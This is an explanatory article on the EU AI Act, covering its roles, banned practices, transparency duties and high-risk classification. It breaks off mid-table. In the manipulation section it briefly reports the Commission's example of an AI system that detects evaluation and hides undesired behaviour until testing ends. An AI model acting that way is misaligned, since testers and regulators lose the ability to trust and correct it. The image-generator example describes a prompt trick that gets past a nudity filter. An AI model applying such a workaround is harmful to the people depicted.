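# The EU AI Act: banned practices, high-risk systems, general-purpose models and the delayed deadlines

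## The Act's roles, risk tiers and technical standards

The *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI. It bans some uses of AI, sets safety and documentation rules for those it classes as high-risk, requires companies to disclose certain chatbots and synthetic content, and puts separate duties on the makers of general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPTs and Google's Gemini. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts apply from different dates, the last in August 2028.

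The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the law in 2021 and based it on the New Legislative Framework, the EU's common template for product safety law. Under this template, makers of toys, lifts or medical devices check their goods before sale, put a CE mark on them and answer to national inspectors afterwards. This is why a law partly about discrimination and surveillance often uses phrases like "placing on the market". The choice also had a legal reason, because the Act rests mainly on the EU's power to keep its single market whole. One motive given in its recitals (the numbered explanations before the articles) is the risk that each member state would write its own AI rules. Member states therefore may not restrict AI further unless the Act lets them, as it does for laws that protect workers better.

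The Council, where national governments sit, and the European Parliament then changed the draft. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing on the law's timeline, lists the chapter on general-purpose models among their additions to the 2021 proposal. The two institutions reached a deal in December 2023, and the text appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July 2024. Two years later they amended it through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, which has been in force since 27 July 2026. The amendment postponed the high-risk rules, added two bans and reworded several of the provisions below.

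### Systems, models, providers and deployers

Article 3 of the AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", such as forecasts, text, suggestions or decisions about people. Recital 12 explains that the inference requirement excludes software that only executes rules written entirely by people. A payroll program with a fixed tax table is therefore not an AI system, but a program that has learned from past hires how to rank applicants is. A system "may" adapt after release but doesn't have to, so a model that its makers froze before sale still counts.

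Under recital 12, some logic-based programs that reason from encoded knowledge also count as AI systems, so the boundary is less clear than that example suggests. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) give no complete list of the systems covered and warn against applying the definition mechanically. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means.

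A general-purpose model is an AI model that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many different systems. It is a component that becomes part of an AI system when someone adds the rest, such as an interface and a purpose.

The Act assigns duties by role. A provider develops a system or model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name, whether or not it charges for it. Placing on the market means making the system or model available in the EU for the first time, in the course of a commercial activity. Putting into service means supplying a system for first use, including the provider's own use, so an organisation that writes a tool only for itself is also a provider. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. Importers, distributors and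 the EU representatives of non-EU providers have smaller roles.

Suppose a laboratory in California releases a large language model. A software company in Dublin uses it to build a CV-sorting tool, which it sells under its own brand. A retailer in Lyon buys the tool and uses it to choose whom to interview.

- The laboratory is the provider of a general-purpose model. It owes documentation about the model, among other things, whatever the Dublin company does with it.
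- The Dublin company is the provider of an AI system. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview page, gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use, so this company has to manage the tool's risks, document it and assess it before sale.
- The retailer is a deployer. It has to use the tool as the instructions prescribe and put competent people in charge of overseeing it.

The rejected applicants have some rights but no duties. If the tool also interviews people by chat, the Dublin company must make sure they know they are talking to a machine.

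A company's role depends on what it does, so its role can change. If the retailer put its own brand on the tool, or substantially modified it, Article 25 would make the retailer the provider of that high-risk system. The 2026 amendment specifies what the original provider must then hand over: technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it has clearly stated that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

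### Where the Act applies

Article 2 of the AI Act covers any provider that places a system or model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based, and any deployer established or located in the EU. It also covers providers and deployers abroad when people use the system's output in the EU. The Act therefore applies to a recruitment agency in Singapore that ranks candidates with a screening tool and sends the ranking to a client in Madrid, even though the agency sends no software to the EU.

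Some activities are outside:

- **Military, defence and national security.** The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for these purposes, and it makes no difference whether a ministry or a private contractor uses them. Recital 24 extends this to a civilian product that an army takes up. The civilian sales of the same product stay inside the Act.
- **Research.** Systems and models that someone develops and puts into service solely for scientific research are out, and so is any research or testing before a product reaches the market. Testing in real-world conditions is not.
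- **Personal use.** A person who uses AI in a purely private, non-professional way has no deployer duties. The company that made the tool keeps all of its own.

Open-source systems get a weaker exemption. The Act exempts a system released under a free and open licence only if it is not high-risk and is not subject to the bans or the transparency duties, so the exemption covers few of the systems people worry about.

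### Four tiers, and models on a track of their own

The European Commission presents the Act as a pyramid with four levels of risk. The top level covers the practices that Article 5 bans, such as social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The Commission counts nine banned practices, but it counts the two bans from 2026 as one. Those two bans cover AI that produces intimate images without consent and AI that produces child sexual abuse material.

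High-risk systems are the tier below banned practices. A system can be classified as high-risk either under product safety law, as with AI in robot-assisted surgery, or because its use is on a list of sensitive uses that includes exam scoring and credit scoring. The next tier covers systems that risk deceiving people and are therefore subject to disclosure duties. The bottom tier covers all other systems, which in the Commission's view make up most AI. The maker of a spam filter, for example, has no specific obligations under the Act beyond the AI literacy duty, although data protection, consumer and employment law still apply.

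The pyramid is misleading in that a system can belong to more than one level. Article 50's transparency duties apply in addition to the high-risk rules, so the high-risk chat-based interviewer in the example above also has to disclose that it is a machine.

General-purpose models are not on the pyramid, because its tiers mostly sort systems by purpose and a general-purpose model has no single purpose. The same model can write birthday poems in one product and rank job applicants in another. The law therefore regulates systems by the risks they pose and models by their capabilities, according to the European Parliament briefing. Every provider of a general-purpose model has a basic set of duties. Providers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", have additional duties, and the Act uses training compute as a first test to identify these models.

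The Act's duties for models and for systems apply separately. A model does not become high-risk because one customer built a high-risk product on it, and a provider that meets its duties for the model has not necessarily met those for a system. A company that sells a chatbot running on its own model has both sets of duties. The Dublin company, however, is responsible for a tool whose most important part it did not make and may be unable to inspect. To address this, the Act requires whoever supplies a model for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of open-source tools and components are exempt from this requirement, but the 2026 amendment excludes general-purpose models from the exemption.

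### Transparency: chatbots, marks and deepfakes

Article 50 of the AI Act contains five disclosure duties, which have applied since 2 August 2026.

| Situation | Who must act | Duty | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A system interacts directly with people | Provider | Design it so that people learn they are dealing with AI | Cases where this is obvious to a reasonably observant person |
| A system generates audio, images, video or text | Provider | Mark the output in machine-readable form, so that software can detect it as artificial | Aids for standard editing; tools that do not substantially alter the user's input |
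| Emotion recognition or biometric categorisation | Deployer | Tell the people exposed to it that it is operating | Uses that the law permits against crime |
| A deepfake | Deployer | Disclose that the content is artificial | Evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works need only a disclosure that does not spoil them |
| AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Deployer | Disclose that the text is artificial | Text under human review or editorial control, for which someone holds editorial responsibility |

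The other four duties also have exceptions for crime-fighting, but a chatbot through which the public reports crimes must still identify itself. People must always receive the information clearly, and no later than their first interaction or exposure.

The second duty requires a mark that a platform's software can read but a viewer may never notice, such as a watermark or signed metadata. The last two require a label meant for people. The company that made the generator must mark a commercial deepfake, and whoever uses the generator must label it. The definition of a deepfake covers images, audio and video that resemble existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. It does not cover text, so an AI-written product description needs a mark but no label.

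The Act's wording leaves two gaps. Someone who makes a deepfake in a purely private capacity is not a deployer and does not have to label it, so the machine-readable mark is the only safeguard. Whether this gap matters depends on how well marks survive cropping, compression and deliberate removal, and the Act requires only what is technically feasible, taking cost and the state of the art into account. Generators already on sale before 2 August 2026 had four extra months, until 2 December, to begin marking. The second gap is that a newspaper may print AI-written articles without any notice if an editor checks them and takes responsibility for them. This exemption looks deliberate, since a named publisher takes the place of the label.

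A voluntary code of practice on marking and labelling covers the technical side. It is separate from the 2025 code for general-purpose models. Independent experts drew it up and the Commission published it on 10 June 2026, as Munch (2026) reports in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have since confirmed that the code is adequate for demonstrating compliance, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026). On its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* page, the Commission says that companies that don't sign must show compliance by other, equally adequate means. A firm with no marking technique of its own therefore has a fair reason to sign.

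The European Commission approved draft guidelines on the whole of Article 50 less than two weeks before the article's duties began. Its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) is dated 20 July and postpones formal adoption until the translations are finished. The guidelines are not binding, but in its *EU AI Act Update*, Stephenson Harwood expects them to shape how national authorities enforce the rules.

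### AI literacy

Article 4 sets a duty on AI literacy that applies in every tier. AI literacy means the skills and knowledge that people need to use AI with some awareness of its risks. The 2024 text required providers and deployers to take measures to "ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. Since July 2026 they must instead "take measures to support the development of AI literacy of their staff" and of others who operate AI systems on their behalf. The measures must take account of what those people already know, where they will use the system and on whom.

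Companies still have an AI literacy duty under the 2026 amendment, although some summaries report that they do not. The mistake comes from two additions to the text. The amendment gives the Commission and the member states a new task of supporting companies' efforts, and it says that companies need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy" in any individual. The amendment also removes the "sufficient level" of literacy against which an inspector could have measured a workforce. Its recitals cite the burden on smaller firms as the reason. A company that trains its staff imperfectly now has a much lower risk of being in breach, but one that does nothing is still in breach.

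### Goals in the law, details in standards

The Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, for example, but gives no figure or test method. As in other product law, the detail belongs in harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Standards are voluntary, but once the Official Journal lists one, a provider who follows it gets a presumption of conformity. This means authorities presume that the provider meets the requirements the standard covers until someone shows otherwise. A provider who doesn't follow the standard must prove compliance without that presumption. Codes of practice and guidelines don't carry the presumption. The high-risk rules are therefore hard to apply while standards are missing, and the first one, on quality management, came out only in October 2026.

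### The order of questions

Someone who wants to know what the Act demands of a particular product can work through these in turn:

1. Is it an AI system, a general-purpose model or both, and does the Act reach it at all?
2. Who is the provider, and who is the deployer?
3. Does the system do anything that Article 5 bans?
4. If not, is it high-risk, through product safety law or through the list of sensitive uses?
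5. If it is high-risk, what must the provider do before sale, and what must provider and deployer do afterwards?
6. Does Article 50 require a notice, a mark or a label, whatever the answer on high risk?
7. If a general-purpose model is involved, who provides it, and does it carry systemic risk?
8. Which authority supervises each of these duties, and from what date does each apply?

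## Checking a system against the banned practices

Article 5 of the AI Act bans certain uses of AI, so the type of technology rarely determines whether a system is legal. For example, the Act allows face recognition that unlocks a phone but bans building a face database by indiscriminate scraping. Each ban has several conditions and applies only to systems that meet all of them. A system that doesn't meet one of the conditions is usually still subject to the Act, because most systems that are exempt from a ban are high-risk.

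The Act has ten bans, eight from 2024 and two from 2026. The text of the article, reproduced in RGPD's *Prohibited AI practices*, applies seven of the original eight to selling a system, putting it into service and using it, so a provider and a deployer can each break the same ban. The other, on live biometric identification by police, covers only use. The main guide for borderline cases is the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, and their examples do not replace a judgment on the facts of each case.

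Terms of use that forbid a banned practice do not protect a deployer that engages in it. For example, an employer that uses a tool to infer its employees' emotions still breaks the ban. Providers cannot rely on terms of use alone either. The Commission expects the maker of a general-purpose chatbot to build in feasible safeguards against banned uses that it can reasonably foresee.

### Manipulation

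Article 5(1)(a) applies when all of the following are present:

- The system uses subliminal techniques (stimuli too brief or faint to notice), purposefully manipulative techniques or deceptive ones.
- The aim or the effect is to distort someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- The person therefore takes a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
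- That decision causes significant harm to the person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban on manipulation can apply even if nobody intended the system to manipulate. The European Commission counts manipulative techniques that a model learned from its training data or from human raters who rewarded them during training. It gives the example of a well-being chatbot that pushes users into excessive exercise without rest or water. If some users will predictably follow the advice and suffer heart attacks, and the provider has done nothing to prevent it, the ban applies even though the provider wanted to make people healthier. A chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking falls just outside the ban, because temporary discomfort is not significant harm.

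The Act does not define significant harm, but the Commission's factors include the harm's severity, the number of people affected, their vulnerability and whether the harm can be reversed. Bruises normally fall below the threshold. Companion apps are harder to classify because the same design could keep some users engaged and make others dependent. An app that imitates human warmth to keep users engaged is legal, but one that makes them dependent to the point of suicidal behaviour may be illegal. Authorities normally consider how an average member of the affected group would react, but they may look at particular individuals if the system tailors its manipulation to each person.

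The ban does not cover ordinary advertising or persuasion that people can see and evaluate. It usually does not cover a chatbot that states falsehoods by accident either, if its provider has warned users and taken precautions. However, the Commission lists as deceptive a system that learns to recognise when it is being evaluated and hides undesired behaviour until the evaluation ends. That example fits the ban's conditions awkwardly, because the system must have distorted a person's decision. That person is presumably the tester who approves the system.

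### Exploiting age, disability or hardship

Article 5(1)(b) protects people whose age, disability or specific social or economic situation makes them easier to influence. It bans systems that exploit that vulnerability with the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour, if significant harm results or is reasonably likely. Unlike the manipulation ban, it does not require proof that the system impaired a person's ability to make an informed decision, because the law assumes that these groups are less able to make one.

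The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities covers a toy that offers children virtual praise for climbing furniture or handling sharp objects, and an algorithm that targets people in poor postcodes with ruinous loans. It does not cover an advertiser that selects customers by their phone model or the size of their city, even though both give some indication of income. Loneliness does not count as a vulnerability under this ban because anyone can be lonely, but a system that exploits it may still break the manipulation ban.

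Accidental bias does not count as exploitation. According to the European Commission, however, it does count once a provider or deployer knows that its system unlawfully discriminates against people in such a situation and that significant harm is likely, but fails to correct the bias.

### Social scoring

The ban in Article 5(1)(c) covers companies as well as governments. It applies only if a system evaluates or classifies people over a period of time, using their social behaviour or personal characteristics, and the score leads to worse treatment. That treatment must also either occur in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or be unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour.

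An insurer is engaged in social scoring if it gets customers' spending records from a bank and uses them to set the price of life insurance, for which they are irrelevant. By contrast, a car insurer can legally raise a driver's premium because a device in the car has recorded speeding, as long as the increase is proportionate to the risk, because the data comes from the activity it insures.

The score must play a sufficiently important part in the treatment, but it need not be the only reason for it. The ban can apply even if one organisation produces the score and another acts on it. Extra inspections count as unfavourable treatment, and a reward may too, since rewarding some people puts the others at a disadvantage. The European Commission nevertheless allows a shopping site to give faster refunds to customers who rarely return goods, because the others keep the standard procedure.

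Some of the Commission's distinctions are narrow. It accepts using data on people's behaviour in refugee camps to decide on their resettlement, because it considers the data relevant. But it also says the ban may cover a camp surveillance system that rates who might abscond. Many of these cases depend on whether the data is relevant, which the Commission often infers from whether national or EU law already permits using the data for that purpose.

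### Predicting crime from a profile

Article 5(1)(d) bans systems that use only profiling or personality traits and characteristics to assess the risk of a person committing a criminal offence. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone. The ban does not apply if the system supports a human assessment that is already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity.

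The ban covers a police force that predicts terrorism from age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status. But if police suspect two people of planning an armed robbery because they discussed buying weapons in dark-web chat groups, officers may use AI to combine location forecasts with number-plate records, since the suspicion came first and has a factual basis.

The Act bans predicting a person's risk of offending based "solely" on profiling, so a police force could try to avoid the ban by adding one token fact to a profile. To prevent this, the European Commission requires any further element to be "real, substantial and meaningful". It is more permissive about courts. In one of its lawful examples, a judge decides on pre-trial detention with the help of a risk tool trained on criminal histories, age group, income and employment status. The accused already faces a charge based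 on facts, but much of what the tool adds is still a profile.

The ban doesn't cover forecasts about places, so police may use AI to predict which streets will have burglaries. But a system that adds a street's score to a resident's profile is assessing a person, so the ban can apply. The ban also doesn't cover predictions about companies or administrative offences, or a business that screens customers to protect its own interests, unless the business acts for the police or under a legal duty to assess the risk of specific crimes.

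### Scraped faces, emotions and sensitive traits

Article 5(1)(e), (f) and (g) contain no requirement of harm. Whether they apply depends on the system's purpose, where it operates and the data it uses.

| Ban | Conditions | A case inside | A case just outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted scraping of face images | The system creates or expands a face recognition database by scraping images indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV | A company copies every face it finds on social networks into a database that clients can search | A developer scrapes portraits to train an image generator and builds no database for recognising people |
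| Emotion recognition | The system infers people's emotions at work or in education, for neither medical nor safety reasons | A call centre monitors its agents' voices for anger | The call centre monitors only its customers' voices |
| Biometric categorisation | The system sorts individuals by their biometric data to infer their race, politics, religion or philosophical convictions, membership of a trade union, sexual orientation or sex life | A shop camera guesses each visitor's religion | A developer labels a lawfully acquired set of photographs by skin colour, to test whether a recognition system works equally well for everyone |

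The emotion ban doesn't cover physical states such as pain and fatigue, which Recital 18 of the Act excludes from the notion of emotion. An alarm for drowsy lorry drivers therefore doesn't need the safety exception. The Act also defines emotion recognition systems as ones that use biometric data, such as faces or voices, so the ban probably doesn't cover software that looks for frustration in the wording of employees' emails. Systems that qualify for the medical or safety exception are still subject to data protection and employment law.

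The categorisation ban covers only the traits it lists. Those traits do not include age, sex or disability, so a camera that estimates customers' ages does not break this ban.

A provider may have no way of knowing where customers will use a general-purpose tool that can read emotions. In that case, the European Commission accepts that the provider may rely mainly on its terms of use and instructions, but expects the provider to act once it learns that a customer is using the tool on employees or pupils.

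### Live biometric identification by police

Remote biometric identification means finding out who people are from a distance, without their active involvement, by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database. Article 5(1)(h) bans its real-time use in publicly accessible spaces for law enforcement. If police run recorded footage through the same software a week later, the high-risk rules apply instead of the ban. The ban also does not cover a supermarket that scans for known shoplifters on its own behalf, but data protection law restricts its use of biometric data.

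Police may use live identification where it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- searching for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing persons;
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- finding or identifying a suspect in an offence that is on the Act's Annex II list and carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned.

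Even then, police may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for. A force that wants to use cameras at a railway station to find an abducted child would have to proceed as follows.

1. It checks that national law allows live identification for this purpose.
2. It completes a fundamental rights impact assessment and registers the system in an EU database. In an emergency the registration can follow later, but Article 5 makes no such allowance for the assessment.
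3. It sends a reasoned request to a judge or to an independent authority whose decisions are binding. The judge may agree only if objective evidence or clear indications show that the use is necessary and proportionate, and must keep the period, the area and the people concerned to what is strictly necessary.
4. In a justified emergency it may start without permission, but it must request it within 24 hours. If the judge refuses, the force has to stop at once and delete all data and results.
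5. It notifies the market surveillance authority and the data protection authority of each use. They report yearly to the Commission, which publishes aggregated figures.

No authority may take a decision that harms someone legally on the basis of the system's output alone.

The first step leaves much of the decision to national parliaments, because the Act does not itself authorise any police force to use live identification. A member state that wants to allow it must pass a law setting out the procedure and the permitted purposes, and notify the Commission within 30 days. It may permit all, some or none of the three purposes, and may adopt stricter rules than the Act. Ireland and Denmark can also opt out of this ban under their special arrangements on justice and policing. Police could therefore be allowed to use the same camera van in one country but not in a neighbouring one.

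In one of the European Commission's examples, a municipality recruits volunteers to test face recognition in the streets during carnival. Using volunteers does not make the test exempt research, so it still needs checking against the banned practices.

### The two bans of 2026

The two bans in the European Union's 2026 amendment, on non-consensual intimate material and on child sexual abuse material, have applied since 2 December 2026. According to the amendment's recitals, the reason for them is the spread of "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into nudes. The recitals describe the results as sexual violence, in particular against women. They name no company, but the best-known episode in the months before the amendment involved Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Around the turn of the year, users of the social network X used Grok to undress women, and in some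 cases minors, in photographs. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation of X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

The first ban covers realistic images, video, audio and similar material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts or shows that person in sexually explicit activity. It does not apply if the person has given explicit, informed consent to that specific material. The person has to look realistic but the scene does not, so the ban covers a believable nude of a politician on the moon but not a cartoon. It also doesn't cover a virtual fitting room that shows customers in swimwear, because no intimate parts are visible. Brightening an existing intimate photograph does not legally count as "manipulating" it, but making it more revealing does.

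The second ban takes its definition of abuse material from a 2011 directive. Consent is irrelevant, and the recitals include wholly synthetic material. National law can provide a defence for people who act with a legal right, such as police investigators. The recitals extend this defence to red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. This matters to developers because they can hardly show that their filters work without trying to defeat them.

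For both bans, a provider breaks the law by releasing a system in either of two situations:

- **Intended purpose.** The provider means the system to produce such material.
- **Foreseeable outcome without adequate safeguards.** The system's design, training or features make such material a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result, which users can obtain without significant technical modification. In addition, the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent this reliably and to correct misuse that the provider observes or that others report.

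The test for deployers is narrower. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of producing the material. The ban doesn't cover accidental output or lawful work with a system that its provider should have protected better. But a deployer who tricks a well-protected system into producing a nude of a colleague breaks the ban.

It is less clear whether the bans apply to private individuals, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission took the view that criminal activity is never purely personal. If that also holds for the new bans, they would apply to someone who makes such an image at home and shows it to nobody only if criminal law forbids making it.

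Recital 12 of the amendment lists possible safeguards. Some take effect before release, such as removing sexual material from the training data and training the model to refuse. Others work while people use the system, such as prompt and output filters, abuse detection and a channel for reports. The safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and the provider can show that they prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The provider must also take into account foreseeable ways around them.

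### Applying the test to a general image generator

Suppose a company in Tallinn offers a website where users upload a photograph and describe how to change it. The company advertises the service for holiday pictures and product shots, so making nudes is not its intended purpose.

The company then has to work out what an ordinary user can do with the service. If someone can upload a picture of a neighbour, ask for the clothes to be removed and repeatedly get a realistic nude image, the outcome is foreseeable and reproducible. The company may not put the service on the market without safeguards. It therefore trains the model to refuse such requests, filters the output for nudity and tests both safeguards before launch.

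A month later, users discover that asking for a "transparent raincoat" gets past the filter. The original safeguards may still have been adequate, since the law requires only reasonable measures. But once the company has received reports of the trick, it must respond, and it risks breaking the ban if it leaves the gap open. Users who exploited the trick to undress someone have misused the system, whatever the company does. An advertising agency that uses the same website to make pictures of shoes has done nothing wrong.

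Suppose the company also publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that anyone can run it on their own computer. The company can then no longer filter outputs or repair copies already downloaded. Under the recital, which mentions open-source releases by name, corrective measures need only be reasonable given how the provider released the system. In practice, compliance then depends more on what the company does before release. It is uncertain whether its safeguards have to survive retraining. A user who retrains the model on pornography has probably made a "significant technical modification", but such retraining can take little effort, and the amendment leaves unclear whether "significant" refers to the effort or to the effect.

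### Precedents and complaints

The original bans have applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to a market surveillance authority, which can also act on its own initiative. In checks on social scoring, the European Commission makes the provider and the deployer responsible for showing that the practice is legitimate.

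The court rulings in the Commission's guidelines all predate the bans and rest on other law, but several concern the kinds of system that Article 5 now covers. In 2020 a Dutch court held that SyRI, a government fraud-detection system, was unlawful. The guidelines also describe a tax authority that sorts child benefit recipients by low income and dual nationality and drives families into debt, an example they link to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Poland abandoned a system that scored unemployed people after it was found unconstitutional. All three systems would be likely candidates for the social scoring ban today.

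Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice can help in applying the bans to new cases. In 2023 the court held that a creditworthiness score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency, was profiling, and that a score can amount to an automated decision even when another company takes the final step. The Commission relies on this when it applies the social scoring ban to scores from third parties. In 2022, in a case about screening air passengers for links to terrorism and serious crime, the court required people to review every automated match using objective criteria. The Commission considers that ruling relevant to what counts as a human assessment under the crime prediction ban.

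### Whether the bans are too narrow

*Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act* (2025), an academic analysis of Article 5, describes the article's restrictive scope as limited. Several provisions support that view. The ban on manipulation applies only when significant harm is likely, a threshold that EU consumer law does not have. The ban on emotion recognition protects employees and pupils but not shoppers or tenants. The Act bans only police use of live identification systems, with exceptions for three purposes, so companies may still sell them.

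The European Commission defends a narrow reading of the bans because violations interfere most with other people's freedoms and carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The fines are a good argument for a narrow reading, but serious damage to other people's freedoms is a reason to read the bans broadly.

A better defence is that harmful and useful systems can be very similar. Without the harm condition, the manipulation ban would cover the stop-smoking chatbot and security training that sends employees fake phishing emails. An outright ban prohibits a system even if it has safeguards, whereas the high-risk rules allow systems that have the required safeguards. Data protection, consumer and discrimination law also still apply to practices that Article 5 does not ban.

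The bans of 2026 show that lawmakers could omit a harm condition when they could describe the output precisely. The Commission had already listed the generation of child abuse material as an example of harm under the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities, but an authority applying that ban would have had to establish the exploitation, the distorted behaviour and the significant harm. Under the new ban, it only has to examine what the system produces and how the provider safeguarded the system. Manipulation is much harder to define by its output, so a ban on it probably needs some test of harm.

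The defence is weaker for systems just outside a ban, because it depends on the high-risk rules applying to many of them. The 2026 amendment postponed those rules for listed uses until December 2027. Until then, a police risk tool that adds a few solid facts to a profile avoids the ban without having to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

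## Deciding whether a system is high-risk

A system that Article 5 doesn't ban may still be high-risk. Article 6 of the AI Act sets out two routes to high-risk status, and either is enough. The product route, in Article 6(1), covers AI in goods that EU safety law already regulates, such as lifts and medical devices. The listed-use route, in Article 6(2), covers AI for listed sensitive purposes, such as hiring and border control. High-risk status neither bans a system nor authorises its use, so a police force that buys a listed tool still needs a legal basis in other law for using it.

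The most detailed guide to both routes is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which came out on 19 May, more than three months after the Act's deadline for the guidelines. The compliance company Secure Privacy (2026) reports that the Commission extended the consultation on the draft to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. The Commission appears not to have adopted one by early December. Even the final version won't be binding. The draft predates the July amendment, so its chapter on products quotes a definition that has since changed.

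### Intended purpose

Both routes depend on the system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Misuse by a customer doesn't affect the classification, even if the provider could have foreseen it. However, a customer who gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose becomes the provider of a high-risk system.

A provider can't avoid the high-risk classification just by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service. If a company's terms exclude recruitment but its website shows its AI office assistant shortlisting job candidates, the European Commission treats the assistant as high-risk. The Commission also treats a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, particularly if those uses are feasible and foreseeable.

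That view is open to challenge, because the Act defines a system's purpose by what the provider specifies, while the Commission is inferring a purpose from what the provider left out. If the final version keeps this view, makers of general-purpose assistants will have to either rule out the listed uses clearly in all their materials or meet the high-risk requirements.

### The product route

A provider can work through the product route in three questions:

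1. Does one of the laws in Annex I cover the product? The annex lists EU safety laws, not individual products. They deal with toys, lifts, radio equipment, gas appliances, medical devices, cars and aircraft, among other things, and they include consumer goods.
2. Is the AI system itself the product, or is it a safety component of the product?
3. Does the law in question require an outside body to assess the product before sale?

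The system is high-risk only if the answer to all three questions is yes. An AI system is itself the product if its provider sells it independently and the safety law regulates it directly, as with diagnostic software that counts as a medical device. Otherwise, it must be a safety component to qualify.

Under the definition in the European Union's 2026 amendment, a component can qualify in two ways. Either its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property, or its failure or malfunctioning endangers them. The provider largely controls the answer on purpose, because it writes the description. It has less control over the answer on failure, which depends on how the product behaves. The European Commission's draft includes these examples:

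| AI system | Intended purpose | What a failure could cause | Safety component? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera system that stops a factory robot when a person comes near | Preventing injury | The robot hits someone | Yes |
| Combustion optimiser in a household gas appliance | Saving energy | Carbon monoxide, fire or explosion, if the appliance's design allows it | Yes |
| Controller for lift doors | Running the lift efficiently | The doors injure a passenger | Yes |
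| Thermostat that learns a household's routine | Comfort and lower bills | A cold house or a higher bill | No |
| Music recommender in a connected toy | Entertainment | The wrong song | No |

The amendment added an exclusion in Article 6(1a) for AI systems used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. These systems don't qualify as safety components. But under Article 6(1b), such a system still qualifies if its failure would endanger health and safety, so the combustion optimiser remains a safety component. The exclusion therefore changes less than its wording suggests, and it largely matches the Commission's reading of the old definition in May.

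The definition of a safety component mentions danger to property, but Article 6(1b) mentions only health and safety. So it is unclear whether a convenience feature counts as a safety component if it could damage only property, for example by flooding an empty cellar.

According to the European Commission, the answer to the third question is still yes when a safety law lets a manufacturer skip the outside assessor by applying harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. A toymaker whose toy contains an AI safety component therefore can't avoid the high-risk category by choosing the standards, and lawmakers wrote the same rule into the recitals of the 2025 toy safety regulation. But the 2026 amendment confirms that a manufacturer with this option doesn't have to hire an outside assessor merely because its product contains high-risk AI, provided that it also applies standards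 or common specifications for all the AI Act's own requirements.

Under the new Article 6(1c), an outside assessment doesn't count toward the third condition if the law requires it solely for risks other than health and safety, such as radio interference. Without this rule, a connected appliance could have met the condition because of its antenna.

### Why machinery is now in Section B

The AI Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products under Section A of Annex I, such as toys and medical devices, alongside each product's own safety law. Only a few of the Act's provisions apply to products under Section B, such as cars and aircraft, and the EU has to write matching requirements into each sector's own rules.

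The 2026 amendment moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B. The AI that stops a factory robot is still high-risk under Article 6(1), but machinery law will set out the robot manufacturer's duties. The Commission must add requirements to that law that reflect the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, including quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028, the same day as the high-risk rules for other products.

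The amendment requires a level of protection "consistent with" the AI Act, so the move shouldn't formally lower protection, but its practical effect depends on how the Commission words the new requirements. Machinery law deals with health and safety, so it is poorly suited to rules that also protect people from discrimination. But the move doesn't affect the listed-use route. Software that rates a machine operator's performance, for example, remains high-risk under Annex III, and the AI Act's requirements apply to it directly.

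### The listed-use route

Annex III lists eight areas and a closed set of uses within each. A system for schools or courts is high-risk only if it is intended for one of those uses. The table gives one listed use from each area and a similar use that isn't high-risk, either because it isn't listed or because an exemption applies. Most of the examples come from the European Commission's draft.

| Area | A listed use | A similar use that isn't high-risk |
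|---|---|---|
| Biometrics | Searching recorded CCTV footage for faces from a database | Comparing a traveller's face with the photo in their passport |
| Critical infrastructure | Acting as a safety component in the supply of drinking water | Acting as a component solely for cybersecurity |
| Education and training | Scoring exams | Sorting school applications by the grade each child would enter |
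| Employment | Ranking job applicants | Helping a jobseeker improve their own CV |
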